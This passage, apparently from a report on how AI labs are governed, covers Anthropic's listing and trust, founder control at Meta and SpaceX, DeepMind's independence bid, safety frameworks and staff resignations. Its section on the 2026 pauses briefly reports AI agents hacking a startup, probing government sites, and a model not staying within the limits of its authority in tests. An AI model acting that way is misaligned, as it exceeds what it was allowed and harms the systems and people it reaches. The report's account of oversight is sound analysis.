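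Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share disappears or passes to someone who doesn't share the company's mission. The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose. This is a weak safeguard because the law gives directors wide freedom to weigh that purpose against profit.

### The listing

Anthropic announced a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026 and published the prospectus on 26 October. It first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Strong demand let it sell about 980 million at $83, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, which valued the company at about $2 trillion.

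Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. SpaceX's total later reached $85.7 billion because its banks used their option to sell extra shares, so Anthropic holds the record only if those shares are excluded. Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately from six technology companies, including its suppliers Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft.

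Investors evidently didn't mind having so little control, or minded it less than missing the shares. Some evidence supports their choice. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that technology companies that listed with several share classes since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years. Founder control may not be the cause, since the founders of very promising companies are the ones who can insist on it.

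On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to have confidence in its systems before training and deploying them. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Zvi found the prospectus much less firm. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

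The promise would be hard to enforce. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity", but its directors may put safety first without being required to, whereas OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety matters. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* notes that the law requires no independent audit of whether a company keeps to its purpose. Since the listing, shareholders with $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price, can sue over how the directors balance competing interests. Anthropic has no known agreement with an attorney general like the one that binds OpenAI.

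### Would it have survived November 2023?

If the trustees came to believe, as OpenAI's directors did, that they couldn't trust what their chief executive told them, the four directors elected by the trust could dismiss Amodei. If some of those directors refused, the trustees could replace them and try again. OpenAI had no comparable body that could replace directors, so when Sutskever changed his mind, the others lost a quarter of the board's remaining votes and their only ally among the staff.

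Anthropic's investors would have fewer ways to fight back than OpenAI's did. Their votes couldn't reverse the decision, and they would have no pending share sale to cancel. Anthropic could also survive a long dispute without raising more money. It held $131.8 billion in cash at the end of September, and Hindustan Times puts the company's own proceeds from the public sale at about $79.4 billion.

But Anthropic depends heavily on its suppliers. The Tech Portal reports that it has promised to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing capacity, and must pay $69.8 billion of that within a year. Its cash and the proceeds of the public sale would cover that year's payments three times over, but less than a quarter of the total. Partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run the online marketplaces that bring in about 48% of Anthropic's revenue, according to International Business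 Times Australia, so they can worry the board even without votes. Large fixed bills also put steady pressure on everyone at Anthropic, including directors with no shares, to keep releasing products that sell.

The design also does little to give the people overseeing the company independent information about it. Like OpenAI's outside directors, the trustees don't see the company's daily work. Two outside directors, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, sit on the board's safety and risk committee, but they too depend on what management shows them. Daniela Amodei chairs the board and sits on its nominating committee, so a plan to dismiss her brother would be hard to hide from her.

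The hardest pressure to resist would come from the staff. Their shares now have a public price, so they would see within minutes how much a dismissal had cost them. Most existing shareholders can't sell freely for up to 180 days after the listing, though employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. Once those limits end, employees who have sold some of their shares will have less to lose from a falling price than OpenAI's staff did in 2023, when their payout depended on a single sale. Those who have pledged shares to charity also have less to lose personally, but they may feel strongly about what their donations were going to fund.

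Most importantly, the other founders are the people most likely to lead a revolt, and they already have votes. They include the heads of compute, science and interpretability research (the study of how models work internally), and the group has stayed together since 2021. If they objected to Amodei's dismissal, they could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in the letter that helped reverse Altman's dismissal. If Zvi is right about the prospectus, they could also ask employees to help them overrule the trust and reinstate Amodei by a vote.

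Anthropic's founders might lose more by leaving than Altman's supporters would have. If a founder who quits the company also has to leave Founder LLC, a walkout by five or more of the seven would start the countdown that ends their 50.1%, leaving the trust in control. The founders would therefore have good reason to stay and oppose the trustees from inside the company, where the trustees would need the support of at least some employees.

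## Control by a founder or parent at Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's founders share power with a trust, but at Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind a founder or parent company makes the final decisions. DeepMind's founders foresaw their parent company's control and spent years trying to prevent it.

### DeepMind's attempt at independence

DeepMind was an independent London start-up until Google bought it in 2014. Its founders, including Demis Hassabis, needed Google's money and computers but didn't want Google to control everything they built. According to one unnamed person cited by the Economist's magazine *1843*, whose account 9to5Google relays, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology unilaterally and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that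 DeepMind created.

On paper, this resembled the right to govern AGI that OpenAI's nonprofit later kept. But the contract was private, so outsiders couldn't tell who would decide when a system counted as AGI, or what the ethics board could do until then.

The founders later spent years negotiating with Google for more independence, according to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Verge Today. Among other things, they proposed giving DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google refused, and DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over. A council of Google executives would review its work instead.

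DeepMind's founders seem to have had little to offer Google in exchange for a nonprofit structure. Google already owned the company and was covering its large losses, so their bargaining position had been strongest before the sale. A nonprofit structure might not have given them much real authority anyway, since Google would still have supplied the money and compute, as Microsoft did for OpenAI.

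Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in 2023 and put Hassabis in charge. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the unit's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis wrote that he was handing over daily operations to focus on the big picture. His new title probably carries little formal power, since a chairman normally leads a board and Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders to elect one.

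An engineer told Fortune (2026) that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time, and workers described a steady shift of power towards Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Google disputes that shift and says that DeepMind keeps separate leadership and research autonomy. That may be true, but Google can withdraw the autonomy at any time.

Jeff Dean, the unit's chief scientist, announced on the same day that he was leaving to start Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation. He told the New York Times that the company might make decisions against its purely financial interests. Dean will have more legal independence than DeepMind's founders ever got, but he will still depend on Google, which will invest in Discovery Loop and supply its cloud computing.

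### How Zuckerberg controls Meta

Mark Zuckerberg has 60.8% of the votes at Meta with about 13.5% of the shares. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, lists 2,196.0 million Class A shares with one vote each and 342.4 million Class B shares with ten votes each as of 1 April 2026. Zuckerberg controlled 341.8 million of the Class B shares and 0.6 million of the Class A shares.

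- Zuckerberg's votes: (341.8 million × 10) + 0.6 million = about 3,419 million
- All votes: (342.4 million × 10) + 2,196.0 million = about 5,620 million
- Zuckerberg's share of the votes: 3,419 ÷ 5,620 = 60.8%

A founder who holds all of the Class B stock, which carries ten votes per share, needs a little over one-eleventh of the company, or 9.1%, to outvote everyone else. Zuckerberg could therefore sell almost a third of his shares and keep his majority, assuming the shares he sold became Class A, as founders' shares usually do when sold.

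Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect all twelve of Meta's directors, and to elect replacements for any who tried to dismiss him. Eleven of the twelve count as independent under Nasdaq's rules, but those rules concern directors' ties to the company rather than who elects them.

Other shareholders can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Two of the ten proposals in May 2026 were about AI. The National Legal and Policy Center asked for a yearly report on the risks of using data improperly to develop AI. The board opposed this report as unnecessary, pointing to Meta's existing privacy reviews. The other proposal asked Meta to assess how its AI chatbots affect data protection.

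Both proposals failed, along with the other eight, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which gives the exact counts. *Meta AGM Results*, from corpgov, a newsletter on company votes, recalculates the counts assuming that Zuckerberg cast all his votes against. That assumption is safe because no shareholder proposal got more than 1.35 billion votes in favour and abstentions never exceeded 35 million, so nearly all of his 3.4 billion votes must have been against.

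| Proposal | Official support | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the use of data in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Link executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

The AI proposals would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes, because other shareholders rejected the data report by about two to one and the chatbot assessment by nearly four to one. Neither proposal would have given shareholders any say over which models Meta trains or releases.

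Zuckerberg's votes defeated the proposals to reduce his power or make it more visible. The proposal for equal votes per share came from NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan, which estimated outside support for the same change at 88% in 2025. Yet about 79% of outside votes in 2026 supported re-electing Zuckerberg as a director. Most other shareholders seem to want him to run Meta but also want the power to remove him.

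### From xAI to SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to publish a report and to have an outsider assess each year whether it was benefiting society and the environment. Delaware law does not require a published report or an outside assessment.

xAI dropped the status in May 2024, according to Nevada records that CNBC found and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* describes. Musk was suing OpenAI over its turn towards profit at the time. The two cases differ, because OpenAI had taken charitable donations and xAI hadn't. But xAI's change shows how little a stated public purpose constrains a company if the person in control no longer wants it. OpenAI Group would need the Foundation's written approval to change its mission,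 and there is no sign that anyone independent of Musk had a similar veto at xAI.

In 2025 xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, formerly Twitter. SpaceX absorbed the combined business before filing for its public offering, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). An investor who objects to how Musk runs the AI lab can no longer sell a stake in it without also selling a stake in SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses.

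Like Meta, SpaceX has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. According to investingLive's (2026) report on the May filing, Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes. Those percentages imply that he owned about half of the voting shares. The shares SpaceX sold to the public in June carried one vote each, so the listing can only have reduced his control slightly.

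Musk's position is stronger than Zuckerberg's for another reason. Under SpaceX's rules, only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), a group of pension fund overseers objected that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose his job only by voting against himself. SpaceX's board therefore lacks the power that OpenAI's directors used to fire Altman in 2023.

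According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended prospectus, Musk also elects a majority of the board as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, and the remaining directors as long as he holds a majority of all votes. If Class B shares convert to Class A when he sells them, and the other Class B holders keep theirs, he could sell more than 90% of his Class B stock and still choose most of the directors.

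### The case for and against founder control

Founder control makes it clear who is responsible for a company's decisions, as Mark Zuckerberg is for Meta's AI strategy. At OpenAI, by contrast, it took two and a half years and a lawsuit to establish roughly why four directors dismissed Sam Altman.

Control by a founder or parent can also make a lab more stable, especially if the parent is rich. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis to argue that the sale to Google gave DeepMind "a parent company that prints cash", which OpenAI and Anthropic still lack. DeepMind doesn't have to raise money from outside investors, so they can't threaten to withhold it.

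Meta's board mainly argues that the company's share structure lets managers focus on the long term. NorthStar notes that Meta lost $214 billion in market value in October 2025 because its AI spending alarmed investors, and that Zuckerberg could keep spending anyway. The same protection from investors could let him delay a dangerous model that they wanted released. But nothing obliges him to, because Meta is an ordinary corporation with no public purpose for its directors to weigh against profit.

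The financial evidence on unequal voting rights is mixed. Meta's board cites "various studies" showing that they don't hurt performance, but doesn't name them. Railpen's *Pre-declaration* (2026), a British pension investor's statement of how it views Meta's votes, cites research showing that any early advantages fade quickly. This is compatible with Ritter's finding that technology companies with several share classes did well in the three years after listing. A founder's judgement is probably most valuable while the company still resembles the one he built. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, recommends phasing out unequal votes over seven years, and Meta has been listed for fourteen.

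Nobody can remove a controlling founder who becomes reckless or loses his judgement. Shareholders can still sue, and in November 2025 Meta's directors agreed to a $190 million settlement over claims that they had failed to supervise Zuckerberg on privacy. But a lawsuit comes after the damage and normally leaves the founder in charge.

Founders can also use their importance to a company to demand more control over it. Fortune (2026) notes that Musk sought at least 25% of the votes at Tesla, his carmaker, and threatened to build his AI elsewhere if he didn't get them.

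The Straits Times cites Meta as an example of the danger of ignoring shareholders. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after resisting activist shareholders on the issue for years. But most of the other shareholders didn't support the activists either. Three months before the settlement, the proposal to link executives' pay to child safety received only 11% of the outside vote.

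Equal voting rights at Meta would transfer power from Zuckerberg to investors, not to the public. BlackRock, a large asset manager, would go from 2.8% of the votes to 6.2%, for example. Zuckerberg would be easier to remove, which is valuable in itself, but the May votes give little reason to think that investors would use their power to demand more caution about AI.

### Why these companies have had fewer open crises

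None of the three companies has had a public fight for control like OpenAI's in November 2023, but this is only weak evidence that they are better governed. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and its staff and investors had enough power to get the dismissal reversed. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder holds most of the votes and runs the company, so no one else has the authority to start such a fight, however badly he governs.

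DeepMind's founders and Google argued for years over who should control AGI, a question at least as important as any OpenAI's board fought over. But they argued in private, and Google could refuse the founders' demands. Meta's voting structure did not change, although 85% of the outside vote favored equal voting rights.

Dissatisfied employees can leave. Several people at Google have said publicly that they resigned over an April 2026 deal that lets the Pentagon use its technology, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Senior researchers have also left for rivals. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, joined Anthropic. Some of these researchers may just have wanted better pay or more interesting work, so their departures are weak evidence about governance. But low morale can hurt a company even without a public crisis. Company sources told Axios that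 it was part of the reason Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late.

The lack of a formal outlet for dissent therefore seems to explain most of the calm at Meta and xAI. Google has a better claim to good governance, because it changed the head of its AI lab at a difficult time without endangering the lab. It could do so because DeepMind's chief executive had a boss. Pichai himself answers to Alphabet's board, but the board would struggle to replace him if Google's founders, Page and Brin, objected.

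## Who decides whether a model is trained or released

Whoever controls a board can choose the chief executive, but boards seldom decide whether to train or release a particular model. OpenAI and Anthropic make those decisions under safety frameworks, which are published rules on the tests a model must pass and the safeguards it must have before further training or release. In both companies, staff assess the danger and the chief executive normally decides, but the companies differ, mainly in who can overrule him.

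### GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to rate how capable a model is at biological and chemical research, hacking, and AI research, with Critical as the top rating. After staff test a model, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether it has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The group makes a recommendation, but Altman or someone designated to act for him makes the decision, Stokel-Walker reports.

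OpenAI's Astra model exposed a gap in this procedure in 2026. Not For Private Gain explains that the framework calls for development to stop when a model reaches Critical, but sets out no safeguards for such a model, because OpenAI meant to add them before it built one. It still hadn't added them by August, when it found that Astra might be Critical at hacking. OpenAI paused some of the work, announced that it would rewrite the framework, and devised safeguards as it went along, including isolated testing environments and extra monitoring. It then rated Astra Critical and began releasing it on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

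The improvised safeguards may have been good, and the new monitoring took about 20% extra compute, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But the executives who had to obey the rules were also rewriting them, with a valuable product waiting. OpenAI committed in the framework to review it at least once a year, yet the version in force that August dated from April 2025. No replacement appeared among the posts that OpenAI's *Safety* page listed between 7 October and 9 November.

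In May 2026, OpenAI published a second, weaker framework to comply with Californian and European law. It doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group the same responsibilities, and it mostly leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking this framework, so the stricter procedure seems to be largely voluntary.

OpenAI has also reorganised the staff who assess its models' safety. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in July. His department now answers to Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said this would give safety engineers a say much earlier, including in launch decisions. The change may well do that, but it puts the people who judge a model's safety under an executive who is also responsible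 for research.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

### The committee that can stop a release

Altman can hold back a model by himself, but his approval isn't necessarily final. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", in the words of the California Attorney General's memorandum. The committee can do this even if a model has passed every threshold in OpenAI's framework. Its members may consider only the mission, as is also true of OpenAI Group's directors on safety matters.

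The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI hasn't published that contract, so outsiders can't tell whether every release needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects. Kolter's trial testimony suggests the committee normally reviews models before release. Besides the two formal requests for a delay, he described many occasions when the committee asked for more data "prior to final review" and delayed a model as a result.

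The committee's power over training is less clear, because the memorandum mentions halting only for releases. To stop a training run, the committee would probably have to use its general approval right, which covers model development. This matters because the worst incidents of 2026 happened while companies were training or testing models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the warning signs at OpenAI beforehand. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

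The committee was much weaker when OpenAI (2024) set it up. Altman was one of its four members, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024, Altman left the committee and the board gave it its present authority. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so the committee's independence depends heavily on the two who don't: Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

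From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in this role he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything else that involves OpenAI. That deals with the obvious conflict of interest, but it deprives the government of an experienced evaluator.

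Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports Christiano's warning that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Appointing someone with this view is some evidence that OpenAI wants a real check. But he is only one part-time member of a committee with no known staff of its own.

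### Claude Mythos 5.2 at Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, ten days before its shares began trading. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, gives the power to approve such releases to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

Anthropic publishes the more thorough assessment, the Risk Report, every three to six months rather than with each model. Staff specialists write it and colleagues criticise it. Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for training or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report and the decision afterwards.

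An exception applies if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger competitors' models already pose. The board and the trust must then both approve the Risk Report. This gives the trustees a veto over the argument that a company in a race is most likely to find convincing. However, Amodei and the officer would presumably be the first to judge whether that argument had played the "major role" that triggers the rule.

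The trust gained some smaller powers in April 2026. It can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Changes to the policy need the board's approval after consultation with the trust, so Anthropic's executives can't formally rewrite the rules alone during a difficult case.

The strictest parts of the policy apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross a threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. Progress compounds, so if models would normally become 9 times better by some measure in a year, doubling the pace would make them 81 times better (9 × 9) in the same time. Anthropic has revised the threshold twice since February and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

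This difficulty had practical consequences in November. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 9 November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But Anthropic has to get an outside review only if the trust asks for one or if a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic can therefore announce that it has met the threshold without automatically triggering a review.

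Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Narasimhan runs a drug company, which is relevant experience for judging whether test results justify releasing a product. But the scaling policy doesn't mention the committee, and Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus for the board to have the final say on releases.

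Anthropic's directors can still intervene, since they have general authority over the business and can dismiss Amodei if he defies them. But they would probably be reluctant to dismiss him over one release. Kolter's committee can take the much less drastic step of stopping a single model while leaving the chief executive in his job.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, when it adopted the third version of its scaling policy. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company will not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released one at least as good.

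Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It argued that if the careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and those that had paused would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also cited the lack of agreement about federal regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

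This argument is reasonable for one company, but every other lab can make it too, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause. Anthropic tries to avoid that outcome with two conditional promises. It will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and the delay will last as long as it keeps a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk of catastrophe, until its own precautions are as good as theirs. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold, and competitors have little reason to supply it. I don't expect either promise to force a pause soon.

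Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. He still thinks Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. In a second post, he argues that nothing in the new policy is a commitment because Anthropic can change it at any time. This slightly overstates the case, since changes need the board's approval and the reporting duties are quite specific. But he is right about his central point that the policy now works only if one trusts the people applying it.

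The old promise would have required a pause even if Anthropic's managers had come to think it unwise. Now Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge each case. They can still choose to pause, and under the policy Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in circumstances its conditional promises don't cover. Anthropic paused some of its work in August.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped or delayed work on their models several times in late summer 2026, mostly after models had got out of control during testing. The table covers decisions that the companies or press reports linked to safety or security, so it leaves out Google's shelving of Gemini 3.5 Pro.

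| When | What stopped | Who is reported to have decided | Board's documented part |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's work on Astra and other hacking-related research, until it met stricter security rules | OpenAI; Glaese explained the decision | None known |
| August | Two weeks of OpenAI's training to prepare models for release | OpenAI | None known |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind | OpenAI | None known |
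| August | Anthropic's external tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | Anthropic | None known |
| By mid-September | Release of a Meta model, Muse | Meta; Zuckerberg announced the delay | None known, apart from Zuckerberg's own seat |
| September | All other training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | None known |
| September | The planned October release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | None known |

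The August pauses at OpenAI affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reports that a significant number of other projects also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. Glaese said staff would have to wait "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The largest run met the standard ten days after the announcement on 18 August.

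OpenAI's September pause was broader. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that further safeguards were in place. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. Shelving Astra was probably the most expensive of the decisions, since its release was only weeks away. OpenAI had still released other models in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol, by 10 November.

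Anthropic disclosed its pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Unlike the other decisions, halting the external evaluations stopped a form of testing rather than a model. That can be sensible if the tests are dangerous, but it leaves the company knowing less about what its models can do. Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

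These cases show that managers will sometimes voluntarily give up time and money for safety. They are much weaker evidence that a board could make unwilling managers stop. The only known cases of a board body delaying a model are the ones Kolter described, and he testified that nobody resisted when his committee used its authority. Boards meet in private, so they may have been involved in some of the other decisions. But management appears to have started each pause and could presumably decide when most of them ended.

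### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Directors and trustees at both companies depend on management for most of the information they act on. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies take in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company and have about as much access as its employees. He committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

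An embedded evaluator should learn more than the outside reviewers under Anthropic's scaling policy. Those reviewers receive a nearly complete copy of a Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can judge whether the company's reasoning is sound, but they mostly have to rely on the evidence it chose to write down. Someone with an employee's access could look at test results as they came in and notice a problem that staff had dismissed or never reported.

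Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised, and he now wants a law to require them. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September recommends similar steps. As of late November, OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any embedded evaluators.

Amodei's other proposals for slowing down depend on other companies or governments. Zvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will host evaluators but won't slow AI development unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also tells investors in the prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own research. The evaluators have no known power to stop a training run or a release, so if they found something alarming, they would have to persuade Amodei, the directors or the public.

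## What employees can do: resignation, disclosure and open letters

Unlike embedded evaluators, employees can refuse to build the models. Few people know how to train a frontier model, several very rich companies want to hire them, and California law generally voids contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. A lab therefore can't easily replace researchers who leave, which is the main reason OpenAI's staff were able to get their board's decision reversed in 2023.

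Pay is the main thing holding employees back. Labs pay much of it in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments, often over four years. Someone with a $4 million grant who resigns after one year keeps $1 million and gives up $3 million. If the shares have tripled in value by then, she gives up $9 million, so resigning costs more as the company does better. Employees also sign confidentiality agreements, and those who complain may fear for their jobs.

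### Resignation and the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company committed 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said the team never got close to 20%. Managers also routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, puts the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

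Proving that OpenAI broke its promise is harder than these figures suggest, because nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, it might have owed the effort 20 units every year, 5 units a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth year. If its total had then grown to 300 units, 5 units would have been less than 2% of it. OpenAI also expected other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their compute. But leaving most of the compute until the fourth year would have been odd, because OpenAI had said it wanted to solve the main technical problems within four years.

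Sutskever never returned to work after November 2023, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortages got worse after that, though another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024. Leike resigned the same week, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The company then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said they would emphasize testing models under development more than theories about future ones.

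Leike ended his posts by telling the remaining staff that he was counting on them to change the culture (Goldman, 2024). Many of them left instead, and by August only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety were still there, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit earlier that year, described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up".

The departures changed little, partly because OpenAI could release its next model without those 14 or so people, whereas in 2023 nearly everyone had threatened to leave at once. Each resignation also left one fewer person inside the company to object.

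### Later departures

Many departures aren't protests. In January 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, lost staff to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that the exits "have more to do with money than otherwise". Shares in a young lab are risky, while OpenAI and Anthropic were already talking about going public. Google and Meta were offering share packages that some researchers could turn into cash within months, which makes slow vesting less effective at keeping people.

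In August 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer and Brad Lightcap announced within days of each other that they were leaving. Mint reported that Brockman said "every departure gets scrutinized" at OpenAI in a way it wouldn't be elsewhere. He has a point, because some leadership changes have nothing to do with how the company is run. Fidji Simo, for example, had stepped back from her job that year because of illness.

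Other researchers did leave in protest, and Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* covers two who resigned in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT would give the company a reason to manipulate its users. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to make sure an organisation's principles guided its actions.

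Jacob Coxon got far more attention when he resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* says his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Mint's *Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quits over AI safety* gives the same number as views, which is more plausible, since one person can account for several views.

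The resignation was new in that important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed with the researcher, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). He added that the risk from present models was low and that Anthropic was trying its best, but that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

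Coxon's resignation probably raised public attention more than it changed the companies' plans. That week Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow down together with other labs, and days later Amodei published his proposals for pacing AI development. But Altman had been talking about pacing since July, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, attribute the surge in public attention to both Coxon's post and the chief executives' statements.

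### How OpenAI kept former staff quiet

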